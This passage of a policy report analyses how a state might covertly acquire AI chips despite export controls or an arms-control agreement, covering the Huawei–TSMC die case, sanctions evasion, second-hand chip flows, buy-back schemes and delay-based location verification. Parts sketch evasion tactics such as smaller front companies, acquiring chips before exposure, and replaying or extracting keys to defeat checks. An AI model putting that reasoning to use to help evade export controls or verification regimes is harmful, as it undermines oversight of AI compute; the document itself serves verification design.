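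### Huawei's chips from TSMC

The best precedent for large-scale procurement through a front involves processors rather than finished servers. US rules have kept the Chinese company Huawei from ordering its AI chips from TSMC since 2020. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes products apart to see who made them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. According to a Reuters report cited in Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce (2024).

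Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a CSIS report in which government officials said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910 dies and that Huawei now had them all. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes them as more than 2 million chips, but that seems to count dies. Huawei's stronger Ascend 910C uses two dies, and Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* estimates about 750,000 finished chips rather than a million, presumably because some fail during assembly. Even at half an H100 each, these would total 375,000 H100e, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled chips.

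So a single deception at the factory may have supplied more computing power than any known server scheme. That supply probably also lasted well after the deception was discovered. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo.

The scheme came to light because TechInsights took apart a processor that Huawei had put on the market. A state that installed the same dies in its own data center and sold none would have avoided that teardown. TSMC might still have noticed the resemblance to Huawei's design, but it evidently hadn't done so before then.

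On the other hand, the route yields only dies. Someone has to add high-bandwidth memory, join the parts and write software for the result. Huawei could do this, but few other organisations could. The public evidence also doesn't show that the Chinese government directed the orders, and Huawei had its own commercial reasons to want the dies.

TSMC has strong reasons to prevent a repeat. In 2025 the US government blacklisted Sophgo and was considering fining TSMC $1 billion or more, according to sources cited in Tweakers' Dutch report *Reuters*. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires foundries to presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process and exceeds certain transistor counts, unless an approved designer vouches for it. Most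 Chinese designers can't overturn the presumption. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put several shipments on hold while it checked them, which TSMC hasn't confirmed. A company trying to do what Sophgo did would have a much harder time, and a front designer outside China would first need approval.

### Sanctioned states and official buyers

Russia shows what a government can buy when it doesn't need to keep its purchases secret. CNAS notes that companies in Hong Kong and mainland China sold about $570 million of American chips to Russia in 2022, despite sanctions. Grunewald and Aird also cite a network that sent more than $65 million of sensitive chips to companies linked to the Russian military between 2008 and 2014, or around $10 million a year. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that a large neighbour that won't cooperate with sanctions helps a sanctioned state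 far more than a clandestine network does.

At $25,000 each, $570 million would buy almost 23,000 H100s, but Russia couldn't simply have bought those instead. The goods it bought came from many manufacturers, whereas AI accelerators come from a few, which can watch their customers more closely. China served as a transit country for Russia, but it would have no comparable neighbour and would have to rely on smaller transit countries, preferably ones that had not signed the agreement.

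CNAS draws a direct analogy to Iran and North Korea, which both built nuclear programs with goods smuggled past export controls. Grunewald and Aird note that nuclear material, unlike chips, gives off radiation that sensors can detect, but that nuclear equipment comes from more suppliers than chips do. Exposure also does not always end a secret program, since foreign governments knew about North Korea's for years and it still built nuclear weapons.

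Chinese institutions close to the state have so far bought restricted chips much as companies do. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, found 56 such chips in procurement records. They cost $1.7 million, and most of the universities and institutes that bought them have ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, which went through companies without the proper credentials. At about $30,000 each, they cost roughly as much as an H100 does abroad, although some may have been cheaper models. The quantities are tiny, and the purchases appeared in records that an outside group could read. The buyers evidently saw little need to hide, so their behaviour is almost no guide to what a military program under an agreement would do.

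Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* also reports an allegation more relevant to state buyers, that Greg Lui sold servers to the Chinese government. If prosecutors prove it, they will have shown that a government agency was willing to buy from a private trader who used the ordinary route through Malaysia and Singapore. They will also have shown the risk of buying this way, because the trader's own records would have led investigators to a customer that a secret program would want to keep hidden.

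### What carries over from the commercial trade

A state could use shell companies, cloud fronts, false end-user papers and relabelled boxes in the same way as the traders, and the November licence rules obstruct both equally. The cases show that one believable front can obtain tens of thousands of chips before anyone stops it.

Past prices are a less exact guide to what a state would pay. Middlemen set the 2024 and 2025 markups when they risked American prosecution but could sell openly at the other end. They would want more if transit countries were also pursuing them and they had no open market. But judging by the earlier figures for 10,000 H100s, a rich government could easily pay more.

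A state could still use the existing middlemen, who already know how to get servers out of Malaysia. But it would have to trust people who sell to anyone, sometimes cheat their customers and may cooperate with prosecutors. Building its own fronts would avoid some of these risks, but its own officers abroad could be caught. Megaspeed was a badly hidden front. Its assets grew from $75 in 2022 to nearly $3 billion in 2024, and Tatlow and Feng (2026) remark in *Megaspeed's megafast money* that if a spy agency was behind it, this was very poor tradecraft. A careful service would keep its fronts smaller and get fewer chips from each.

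The total of 660,000 H100e does not apply to a secret state program, because it reflects the demand of a whole industry. Such a program would be a single customer needing far fewer chips, though it might hide among commercial buyers while the open trade lasted. Taking 5% of the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate would have given it more than 23,000. Few countries other than China have a grey market large enough to hide such purchases. In a small country with no AI industry, even a few hundred servers would be hard to explain.

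A state could more easily tolerate exposure if it came after the chips had been used. In the known schemes, public charges came after about two to three years, while a large training run might take three months. A government that collected its chips within a year might therefore finish training before anyone had a case that would stand up in court. Other governments could act on weaker evidence, but they would still have to be confident enough to accuse a treaty partner. That confidence could take time to reach, since a warehouse of replica servers fooled inspectors for months.

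## Could retired and second-hand chips supply a secret program?

The routes described so far start with new chips, but a state could also buy used chips that companies no longer want. A used chip may have passed through several owners, each with its own records. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 5.2 million A100s, H100s and H200s between 2022 and October 2025, not counting the versions made for China. If 1% went missing, that would be 52,000 chips. Few were on the second-hand market in 2026, because a shortage had made even old chips worth keeping, but the shortage may not last.

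### What owners do with old accelerators

Most owners start by giving an old chip easier work. Companies want the newest chips for training large models, but an older one can run finished models for years and then do ordinary scientific computing. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a sceptical article from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), calls this the "value cascade". CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, moves some chips whose rental contracts have ended to its own service for running customers' models, its managers said on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

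An owner that needs space or electricity for newer hardware can sell its old chips. According to Hashrate Index, a trade publication, large cloud companies sell to smaller ones, partly through firms that specialise in disposing of computer equipment. Some dealers refurbish the chips first, testing them and sometimes adding a warranty. Refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones, which gives dealers a reason to refurbish chips that owners might otherwise have scrapped.

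When a repair shop can't fix a chip, it strips it for memory and other parts. A working chip leaves the supply for good only if someone destroys it, and owners have little reason to pay for that. Companies often shred old hard drives to protect their data, but an accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

Nobody appears to publish how many accelerators end in each of these ways. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from the totals in *AI Chip Sales* because it expects them to make little difference and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still running.

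### How long a chip stays in service

Estimates of an accelerator's working life range from one year to eight or more. An unnamed Google architect gave one to three years in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes three to six. In October 2026, Jensen Huang said the cycle people used to think was four years is probably eight or more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*.

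Huang sells the chips, and most of the others who say they last a long time own many of them, so the best evidence is a contract that a customer is paying for. CoreWeave has rented out A100s until 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the model. The chips may be less than nine years old by then, because Nvidia was still selling A100s in late 2023.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Even if he is right, his statement doesn't show how often chips fail, because technicians can replace the chips inside a server while it stays in service. The repair trade estimates that a chip runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Since repaired chips return to service, that estimate is compatible with a long life.

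Company accounts are a poor guide to when chips will come onto the market, because a company can keep using a chip after fully writing it off. Mark Zuckerberg expects Meta to do so, according to Feeley (2026), *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Companies depreciate equipment by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it, and the big technology firms mostly use five or six years for AI chips, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Meta lengthened its figure to 5.5 years in 2025, while Amazon cut its own from six years to five, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*. The investor Michael Burry claims that such assumptions will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025), but his complaint is about reported profits rather than how long chips stay in use.

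### Old chips became more valuable

In December 2025, owners of older AI chips were probably earning more above their running costs than Princeton CITP estimated when it concluded that they earned little more than those costs. Renting an H100 cost $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and an A100 cost $1.35. An A100 server with eight chips draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, which costs 8 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is only about 6% of the A100's rental price, although owners also pay for staff, buildings and networks.

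Prices then rose, and by October 2026 an H100 cost 35% more to rent than in January. The A100 had also become more expensive, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Rises Overnight After Strong Week* quotes a social media post that put the H100 at $3.28 an hour in September. At that price, renting out one chip continuously would bring in almost $29,000 a year before costs.

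Harrison's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* puts the resale price of a retired H100-class chip at $15,000 to $20,000. She works for a company that resells old equipment, so the figure may be generous. Even at that price, an owner with electricity and customers would do better to keep the chip. Prices for the A100 vary much more. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) lists refurbished 40 GB cards at about $7,800, while one Reddit user reported used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. These are asking prices, not records of sales.

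The shortage may end within the period that matters for an agreement. RenewEconomy's July 2026 analysis *Spitting chips* predicts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028 and that prices for older chips will then fall towards their running costs. The author describes the figures for 2027 and 2028 as directional.

### Why a used chip is hard to trace

Suppose a cloud company sells 2,000 H100s to a disposal firm, which resells them in four lots of 500, and one buyer sells its lot to a dealer abroad. Nvidia or the server builder has a record of the cloud company, which has a record of the disposal firm, which knows its four buyers. To find the 500 chips that went abroad, an investigator would need records from every company in the chain, and one missing or false invoice would break the trail. Dealers can also move chips from one server to another, and then the server's serial number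 no longer helps to trace them.

Old chips are also harder to identify remotely. The A100 has weaker support than later models for attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. A chip on a broker's shelf is switched off, so it can't respond to a remote check.

US export controls apply equally to used and new chips, because the thresholds depend on a chip's performance, not its age. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, well below the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review, but exporting one to China still requires a licence. Foreign resellers are also liable.

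Second-hand chips are difficult to trace in practice. A sale between two American companies isn't an export, so it needs no licence, and the buyer can ship the chips abroad later. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking export documents only for direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because tracing every chip through its resellers would not be feasible. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves out most of the second-hand trade.

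### How many chips could go missing

A simple formula gives the size of the flow:

Untraced chips per year = chips sold in one year × share retired annually × share resold whole × share whose buyer nobody records

If Nvidia sold 1,000,000 chips in some year, owners retire 15% of them annually, dealers resell half of the retired chips intact, and nobody records the buyer of one in five resold chips, then 15,000 chips a year would go untraced (1,000,000 × 15% × 50% × 20%). All of these inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

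The last share depends heavily on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Their share is closer to 60% if we exclude the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Using the 60% figure, if these five recorded every buyer of their old chips and all other owners recorded half of theirs, the unrecorded share would be about 20%, as in the illustration.

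The table uses Epoch AI's sales estimates instead of the round million. It keeps the 50% and 20% and varies only the share of chips that owners retire each year, from 5% in a shortage to 30% in a glut. The last three columns are in H100e per year.

| Chips sold | Number | 5% retired | 15% retired | 30% retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022 | 702,000 | 1,100 | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| A100, 2023 | 193,000 | 300 | 900 | 1,800 |
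| H100 and H200, 2023 | 889,000 | 4,400 | 13,300 | 26,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | 2,670,000 | 13,400 | 40,100 | 80,200 |
| Total | 4,454,000 | 19,200 | 57,600 | 115,300 |

The A100s contribute very little, because there were fewer of them and each is worth about 0.3 H100e. Most of the potential supply comes from chips sold in 2024, which few owners will want to retire before 2027.

A secret program would also get only a small part of these totals, because it would compete with other buyers without records, most of them ordinary small companies and universities. If it obtained one untraced chip in ten, it would collect about 5,800 H100e a year in the middle column and 1,900 in the shortage column. Collecting 10,000 H100e would take nearly two years in the first case and more than five in the second.

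The flow should grow later in the decade. If owners retire chips evenly between the ages of three and six, the range that Epoch AI assumes, the chips sold in 2024 and the Blackwells sold in 2025 will both be leaving service between 2028 and 2030. With the same 50% and 20%, the untraced flow from those two years' sales would be roughly 215,000 H100e a year, and one-tenth of that would be more than 20,000. These amounts will probably be small compared with the supply of new chips by then, since the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But if an agreement had frozen everyone else's computing power, old chips would lose much less of their relative value.

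### Would old chips be good enough?

A secret program that used A100s would need a much bigger site than one with newer chips. The table shows what it would take to assemble 10,000 H100e, based on Epoch AI's figures for each chip and its rule of thumb that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators.

| Chip | Chips needed | Servers of eight chips | Rated power per H100e | Power for the whole site |
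|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 31,700 | about 3,970 | 1,270 watts | 25 megawatts |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1,250 | 700 watts | 14 megawatts |
| B200 | 3,950 | about 490 | 470 watts | 9.5 megawatts |

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a three-month run would cost about $5.6 million on A100s and $2.1 million on B200s, which is little for a government. Princeton CITP argues that a company with limited power will eventually stop finding old chips worth running, because newer ones would earn much more from the same electricity. A state that can't buy newer chips doesn't face that choice, and it could buy the old ones cheaply once companies gave up on them. A bigger problem for the state is that the A100 site would be harder to hide, since it would draw 25 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes.

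A100s are easier to hide than newer chips in one respect. They are air-cooled, and their servers fit in older data halls built for about 20 kilowatts per rack, according to Tom's Hardware. The newest Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. A state could therefore put A100s in an existing government data center without rebuilding it, although it would need more than 1,300 racks at three servers per rack.

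Training on so many chips would be slow and prone to breakdowns. Three times as many chips need roughly three times as many network connections, and each chip spends more of its time waiting for data from the others. At the failure rate from the repair trade, a cluster of 31,700 A100s would have a failure every 35 to 85 minutes, while 3,950 B200s would have one every four to eleven hours. That assumes used chips fail as often as new ones. Wear might make them fail more often, though most chips with early defects would have failed before resale.

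Old chips are better suited to running a model than to training one, because a failure while running it interrupts only one copy. A government that had stolen a model's weights could use A100s to run it at scale. The cheapest A100s have half the memory of an H100, so a very large model might not fit in one server. It would then have to be split across several, and the network between them would again be a problem.

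Used H100s avoid most of these problems because they need no more power or network connections than new ones. The second-hand trade will matter to a secret program mainly when owners start to sell H100s in large numbers.

### Does the shortage solve the problem?

In a shortage, owners retire fewer chips, but dealers have a stronger reason to repair and resell the ones that do leave service, so the supply of used chips falls by a smaller proportion than retirements do. If the retired share in the illustration fell from 15% to 5% while the share resold whole rose from 50% to 90%, the untraced flow would fall from 15,000 to 9,000. The drop in retirements alone would have cut it to 5,000.

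High prices also attract smugglers. In June 2026, an A100 server in China cost about $10,700 per chip, assuming it held eight. That is well above the refurbished price Laurent found, even allowing for the cost of the rest of the server.

The shortage mostly postpones the problem. Chips kept in service today will still exist in 2028 unless they break, so a long shortage builds up a larger stock for owners to sell later. Some of that stock might reach the market suddenly, for example if a cloud company that had borrowed heavily to buy chips failed and its lenders wanted to sell them to the highest bidder.

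An agreement that limited how much computing power companies use for AI could itself create a glut. Owners would have chips they couldn't legally use as intended, just when a cheating state wanted to buy them. Negotiators would need a plan for that surplus before the limits took effect.

### Buy-back and certified destruction

Nvidia or the signatories could buy back retired chips. Buying 15% of the A100s, H100s and H200s sold from 2022 to 2024 would mean about 670,000 chips a year. At $7,800 per A100 and $15,000 to $20,000 per H100, that would cost $9 billion to $12 billion a year. Governments could spend less by leaving out the five largest owners, if those companies agreed to account for their own chips. Prices would also be lower after a glut.

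A state that badly wanted H100s could offer owners more than a voluntary scheme would. Nvidia could put more pressure on owners by refusing to sell new chips to any customer that couldn't account for its old ones. That threat would be strongest during a shortage, when customers are competing for deliveries, but it wouldn't work on a company that was leaving the business.

Destroying the chips would keep them out of a secret program, provided that the right ones were destroyed. A dishonest disposal firm could shred dead chips under the serial numbers of working ones and sell the working ones, much as the Super Micro conspirators allegedly cheated with replica servers. An inspector would therefore have to switch on each chip, or at least a random sample, confirm its identity, and watch it being crushed.

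Inspectors could also test owners before the chips are due to retire. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips chosen at random. An owner that had secretly sold those chips couldn't comply. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, although nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls.

Destroying chips wastes working hardware, and owners of chips worth $15,000 each would resist it. Better records of buyers might reduce the untraced flow as much at lower cost. In the illustration, destroying half of the chips that dealers would otherwise resell cuts that flow from 15,000 to 7,500 a year. Reducing the share sold to unrecorded buyers from 20% to 5% cuts it to 3,750 and leaves every chip in use. Neither measure would recover chips sold to unrecorded buyers before the agreement began.

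## How does delay-based location verification work, and what can it prove?

Delay-based (or ping-based) location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted computer, which limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a few thousandths of a second can't be on another continent. This is the best-studied remote check on a chip's location, and it doesn't depend on invoices, which no longer show where a chip is after enough resales. No government requires it yet.

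The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made an early public case for using delay-based location verification on AI chips. Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper for IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, concludes that designers could probably add the method through software alone. A later paper with the same title draws on interviews with seven professors and sets out a procedure.

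### The exchange, step by step

1. The operator rents servers at known places, mostly from cloud providers, to act as landmarks. They need to be densest in countries that import many chips and near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmark servers time messages to one another. Because the operator knows where each one is, the results show how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
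3. The chip's owner sets the data center's firewall to let the messages through.
4. The chip proves its identity with a digital certificate issued during manufacturing and opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server. Most accelerators can't run this procedure alone, so an ordinary processor passes the messages on.
5. The landmark server sends a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server stops the clock when a valid reply arrives. The server does this about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, because a busy network can only add delay.
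6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the system combines their distances into a region where the chip probably is.
7. The system repeats the check over hours or days, and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise an accomplice near the landmark server could record a valid reply and resend it once the chip was in China. The signature ties the reply to one chip, so a different chip in the same building can't reply in its place.

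### From milliseconds to kilometres

The calculation is short:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres to the chip and back, so the chip is at most half that distance away, or 1,000 kilometres.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the full speed of light |
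|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The last column is the only limit that physics guarantees, because radio and laser links through the air are faster than fibre. Ordinary internet traffic travels through fibre, so the middle column is the realistic limit unless someone has built a faster link to cheat.

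The true distance is usually much shorter than either. Suppose the chip takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds to sign the random number. The signal then travelled for only 8 milliseconds, which allows for at most 800 kilometres of cable. If the cable's route is 1.6 times as long as the straight line, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The landmark server measures only the total delay, so the limit it calculates is still 1,000 kilometres. It could subtract some signing time, but only the shortest time that any such chip might need. Otherwise, a chip that signed quickly would appear closer than it was.

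These delays can only make the circle around the landmark server too large. An owner can therefore make a chip look farther away by slowing its replies, but can't make it look closer without a faster connection than the regulator assumed. This means a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply gives almost no evidence of where it is.

The second paper proposes shrinking the circle with the timings from step 2. For each delay, the system uses a distance that covers about 95% of the pairs of landmark servers that had that delay. The smaller circle is more useful but is no longer guaranteed to contain the chip, because about one circle in 20 will be too small. With five landmark servers and independent errors, there would be a 23% chance that at least one circle wrongly excluded an honest chip. The paper therefore recommends combining the circles in a way that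 tolerates some bad measurements, and repeating the check before anyone opens an investigation.

### Singapore and Hanoi

How well this works for export controls depends on how far the data centre is from China. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within a circle that covers much of Southeast Asia but not Hainan or the Chinese mainland. The longest delay that would still rule them out is about 19 milliseconds if the signal travels through fibre, or about 13 if it travels at the full speed of light. A chip in the same city should reply much faster, even over a poor connection.

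Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark server there could not rule out China, because Guangzhou and Shenzhen are within 1,000 kilometres of Hanoi. To do so, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time for signing and for any detour in the cable.

Adding landmark servers farther from the border would not relax this limit. A server 100 kilometres south of Hanoi is 240 kilometres from China, so it can accept replies that take up to 2.4 milliseconds. But its signal takes 1 millisecond to reach Hanoi and return, which leaves the same 1.4 milliseconds for signing and detours. In general, the allowance for signing and detours can't exceed the time a signal would need to travel from the chip to the nearest restricted territory and back.

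Network delays in the region could easily use up 1.4 milliseconds. According to the second paper, internet providers in countries with less developed networks sometimes route domestic traffic through foreign exchanges. If messages between two buildings in Hanoi went through Hong Kong in both directions, the reply would take about 17 milliseconds, which would show only that the chip was within 1,700 kilometres of the landmark server. An honest Vietnamese data center might therefore fail to prove that its chips are outside China, so failing the test is no evidence that they are inside. A landmark server in the same building would avoid the detour, but someone would have to make sure that nobody moves it.

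The published accuracy figures come from much denser networks. The second paper cites a study that located computers in Europe with a median error under 100 kilometres, using 80 landmark servers drawn from a network of 3,500 machines, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. The European result leaves little margin at 140 kilometres, because half the errors were larger than the median. IAPS puts accuracy at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying another outlet's account, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts it at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. The second paper says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

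### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that, when it was sent, something able to use the chip's secret key was within a certain distance of the landmark server. If the key has never left the chip, the reply also proves that the chip was within that distance. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key.

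The chip's reply doesn't identify its owner or user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running work for an American cloud company or for an intermediary with ties to China. The reply's timing wouldn't distinguish the two. Location verification can't solve that problem, which the rules on remote access are meant to address.

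A reply also doesn't show where the chip will be the next day. If the landmark servers check once a week, a chip that replies on Monday could be in Shenzhen by Wednesday. If smugglers did ship DeepSeek's Blackwells to China after an inspection abroad, as The Information's sources claimed, frequent checks would have shown that the chips stopped replying soon after the inspectors left.

A chip that is switched off or kept offline can't respond. The lack of a response doesn't show where the chip is, but it may still help investigators who know which chips should be responding. If regulators had required the chips in the Super Micro case to report regularly, a warehouse of replica servers wouldn't have been enough to hide the missing chips, because replicas have no keys. Company-1 would have had to explain why tens of thousands of chips weren't responding.

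It could have said that the chips were waiting for installation, which is sometimes true. If Nvidia had exported a million reporting chips and 3% were offline for ordinary reasons at any time (an illustrative figure), 30,000 chips would not reply even without any smuggling. The second paper proposes requiring owners to report events such as a resale or decommissioning, which would explain some of these cases. For chips still in boxes, a regulator would have to set a deadline for the first reply and send someone to inspect the chips if the owner missed it.

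IAPS distinguishes two tasks that need different levels of accuracy. To enforce export controls, a regulator only has to show that a chip isn't in a restricted country, and IAPS thinks chip designers should probably add a method for this as soon as possible. Pinpointing a chip's location anywhere in the world is much harder, and IAPS lists several unsolved problems with it. An agreement limiting AI development would require something closer to the second task. A suspected state might lawfully own thousands of declared chips, so inspectors would need to know whether each was at its declared site. If the method were accurate only to within 20 miles, a chip moved 10 miles to an undeclared building could still pass.

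### Why not use GPS or internet addresses?

GPS is far more precise than delay-based verification, but the chip would have to work out its own position from satellite signals and report it. According to IAPS, about $200 of equipment is enough to imitate those signals. They are also unreliable indoors, where data centers keep their chips.

| Method | Typical accuracy, according to IAPS | Main weakness |
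|---|---|---|
| GPS | about 3 to 100 metres | Easy to fake, and often unavailable indoors |
| Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi | about 50 to 500 metres in most cities | Relies on insecure public networks, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
| Timed replies | about 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Coarse, and needs a network of secure landmark servers |

An internet address shows which network a computer appears to be using, and a VPN (a service that passes traffic through a computer elsewhere) can change it. A VPN doesn't help against a timing check, because the detour makes the reply slower. IAPS thinks GPS and network-based methods are probably good enough for checking companies that are very worried about being caught, such as closely supervised multinationals, but not for checking anyone with a moderate reason to cheat.

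The methods can also be combined. The European satellite system Galileo can transmit authenticated signals, which are harder to fake, and the second paper suggests using them at sites close to a restricted border. Owners would have to install antennas, which seems reasonable to ask of a data center in Hanoi that can't otherwise prove where its chips are.

### The CSET study and the cost

In autumn 2026, CSET published the broadest comparison of the options, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers five kinds of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and timed replies. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Feldgoise.

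They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others, including inspections by mail, fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rate returning randomly chosen chips at short notice as highly effective, though the two groups may have had different procedures in mind.

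The paper then simulates more than 10 million scenarios and estimates what physical inspection and ping-based verification would each cost, and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspection did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario. This is unsurprising, because an inspector has to travel to every site for each check, while a landmark server can check thousands of chips again the next day at almost no extra cost.

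A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, however many scenarios it runs, and no real program exists to compare the results with. Detections per dollar also don't measure how many diverted chips a program would miss. Feldgoise says that ping-based verification has serious limitations and that no one can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter. CSET recommends that BIS initially allow any method that meets the four criteria and use physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

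IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $1 million would buy 29 to 40 H100s. The estimate almost certainly excludes investigating alarms, since sending people to Malaysia to look for 30,000 unresponsive chips would cost much more. Even if the real cost were 50 times as high, it would be about a tenth of the value of the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in three weeks.

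### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can report where the company's chips are, but it is a different system from the one IAPS proposed. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves to monitor errors, temperature and power use. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia said the service contains no hardware tracking, kill switch or backdoor.

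According to Nvidia's technical description, a small program on each server collects measurements from the chips, and each chip signs its measurements with a certificate that Nvidia can trace to its own manufacturing. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or whenever the customer asks. A pass is good evidence that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't show where the chip is. The description doesn't mention landmark servers or the timing of replies, so unless Nvidia has added those since, Fleet Intelligence verifies a chip's identity more strongly than its location.

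The identity check also works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the health of an H100 or H200, but can't verify its identity. Those models probably made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Megaspeed was one such company. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who called the US government's new rules "another hurdle" for honest customers but said his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped them get approved.

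Nvidia gave no start date or list of chips, according to Voltgrid News. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for refusing.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 2% of the A100s, H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by October 2025, based on Epoch AI's sales estimate. The share is smaller if Blackwells are included. Megaspeed alone may have imported more GPUs than Fleet Intelligence covers.

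The new requirement will help most if Nvidia compares the chips that report with the chips it sold. A dishonest cloud company could install the software on the servers it kept and leave it off the ones it sent to China. Nvidia would notice only if it knew how many chips the company had bought, including through resellers, and asked about the ones that weren't reporting.

### The Chip Security Act

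Congress may go further than Nvidia has. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, followed with a House version. According to CSIS, the original Senate bill would require advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as periodic location checks with a server, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

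The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would not require delay-based location verification. Its definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows the required mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would decide which to require.

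Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, sensibly criticizes the text for requiring only "periodic" audits and for giving the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. Periodic audits need not be a surprise, so owners could prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with their replicas. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026 with that deadline unchanged, the rule might not arrive until the end of 2027.

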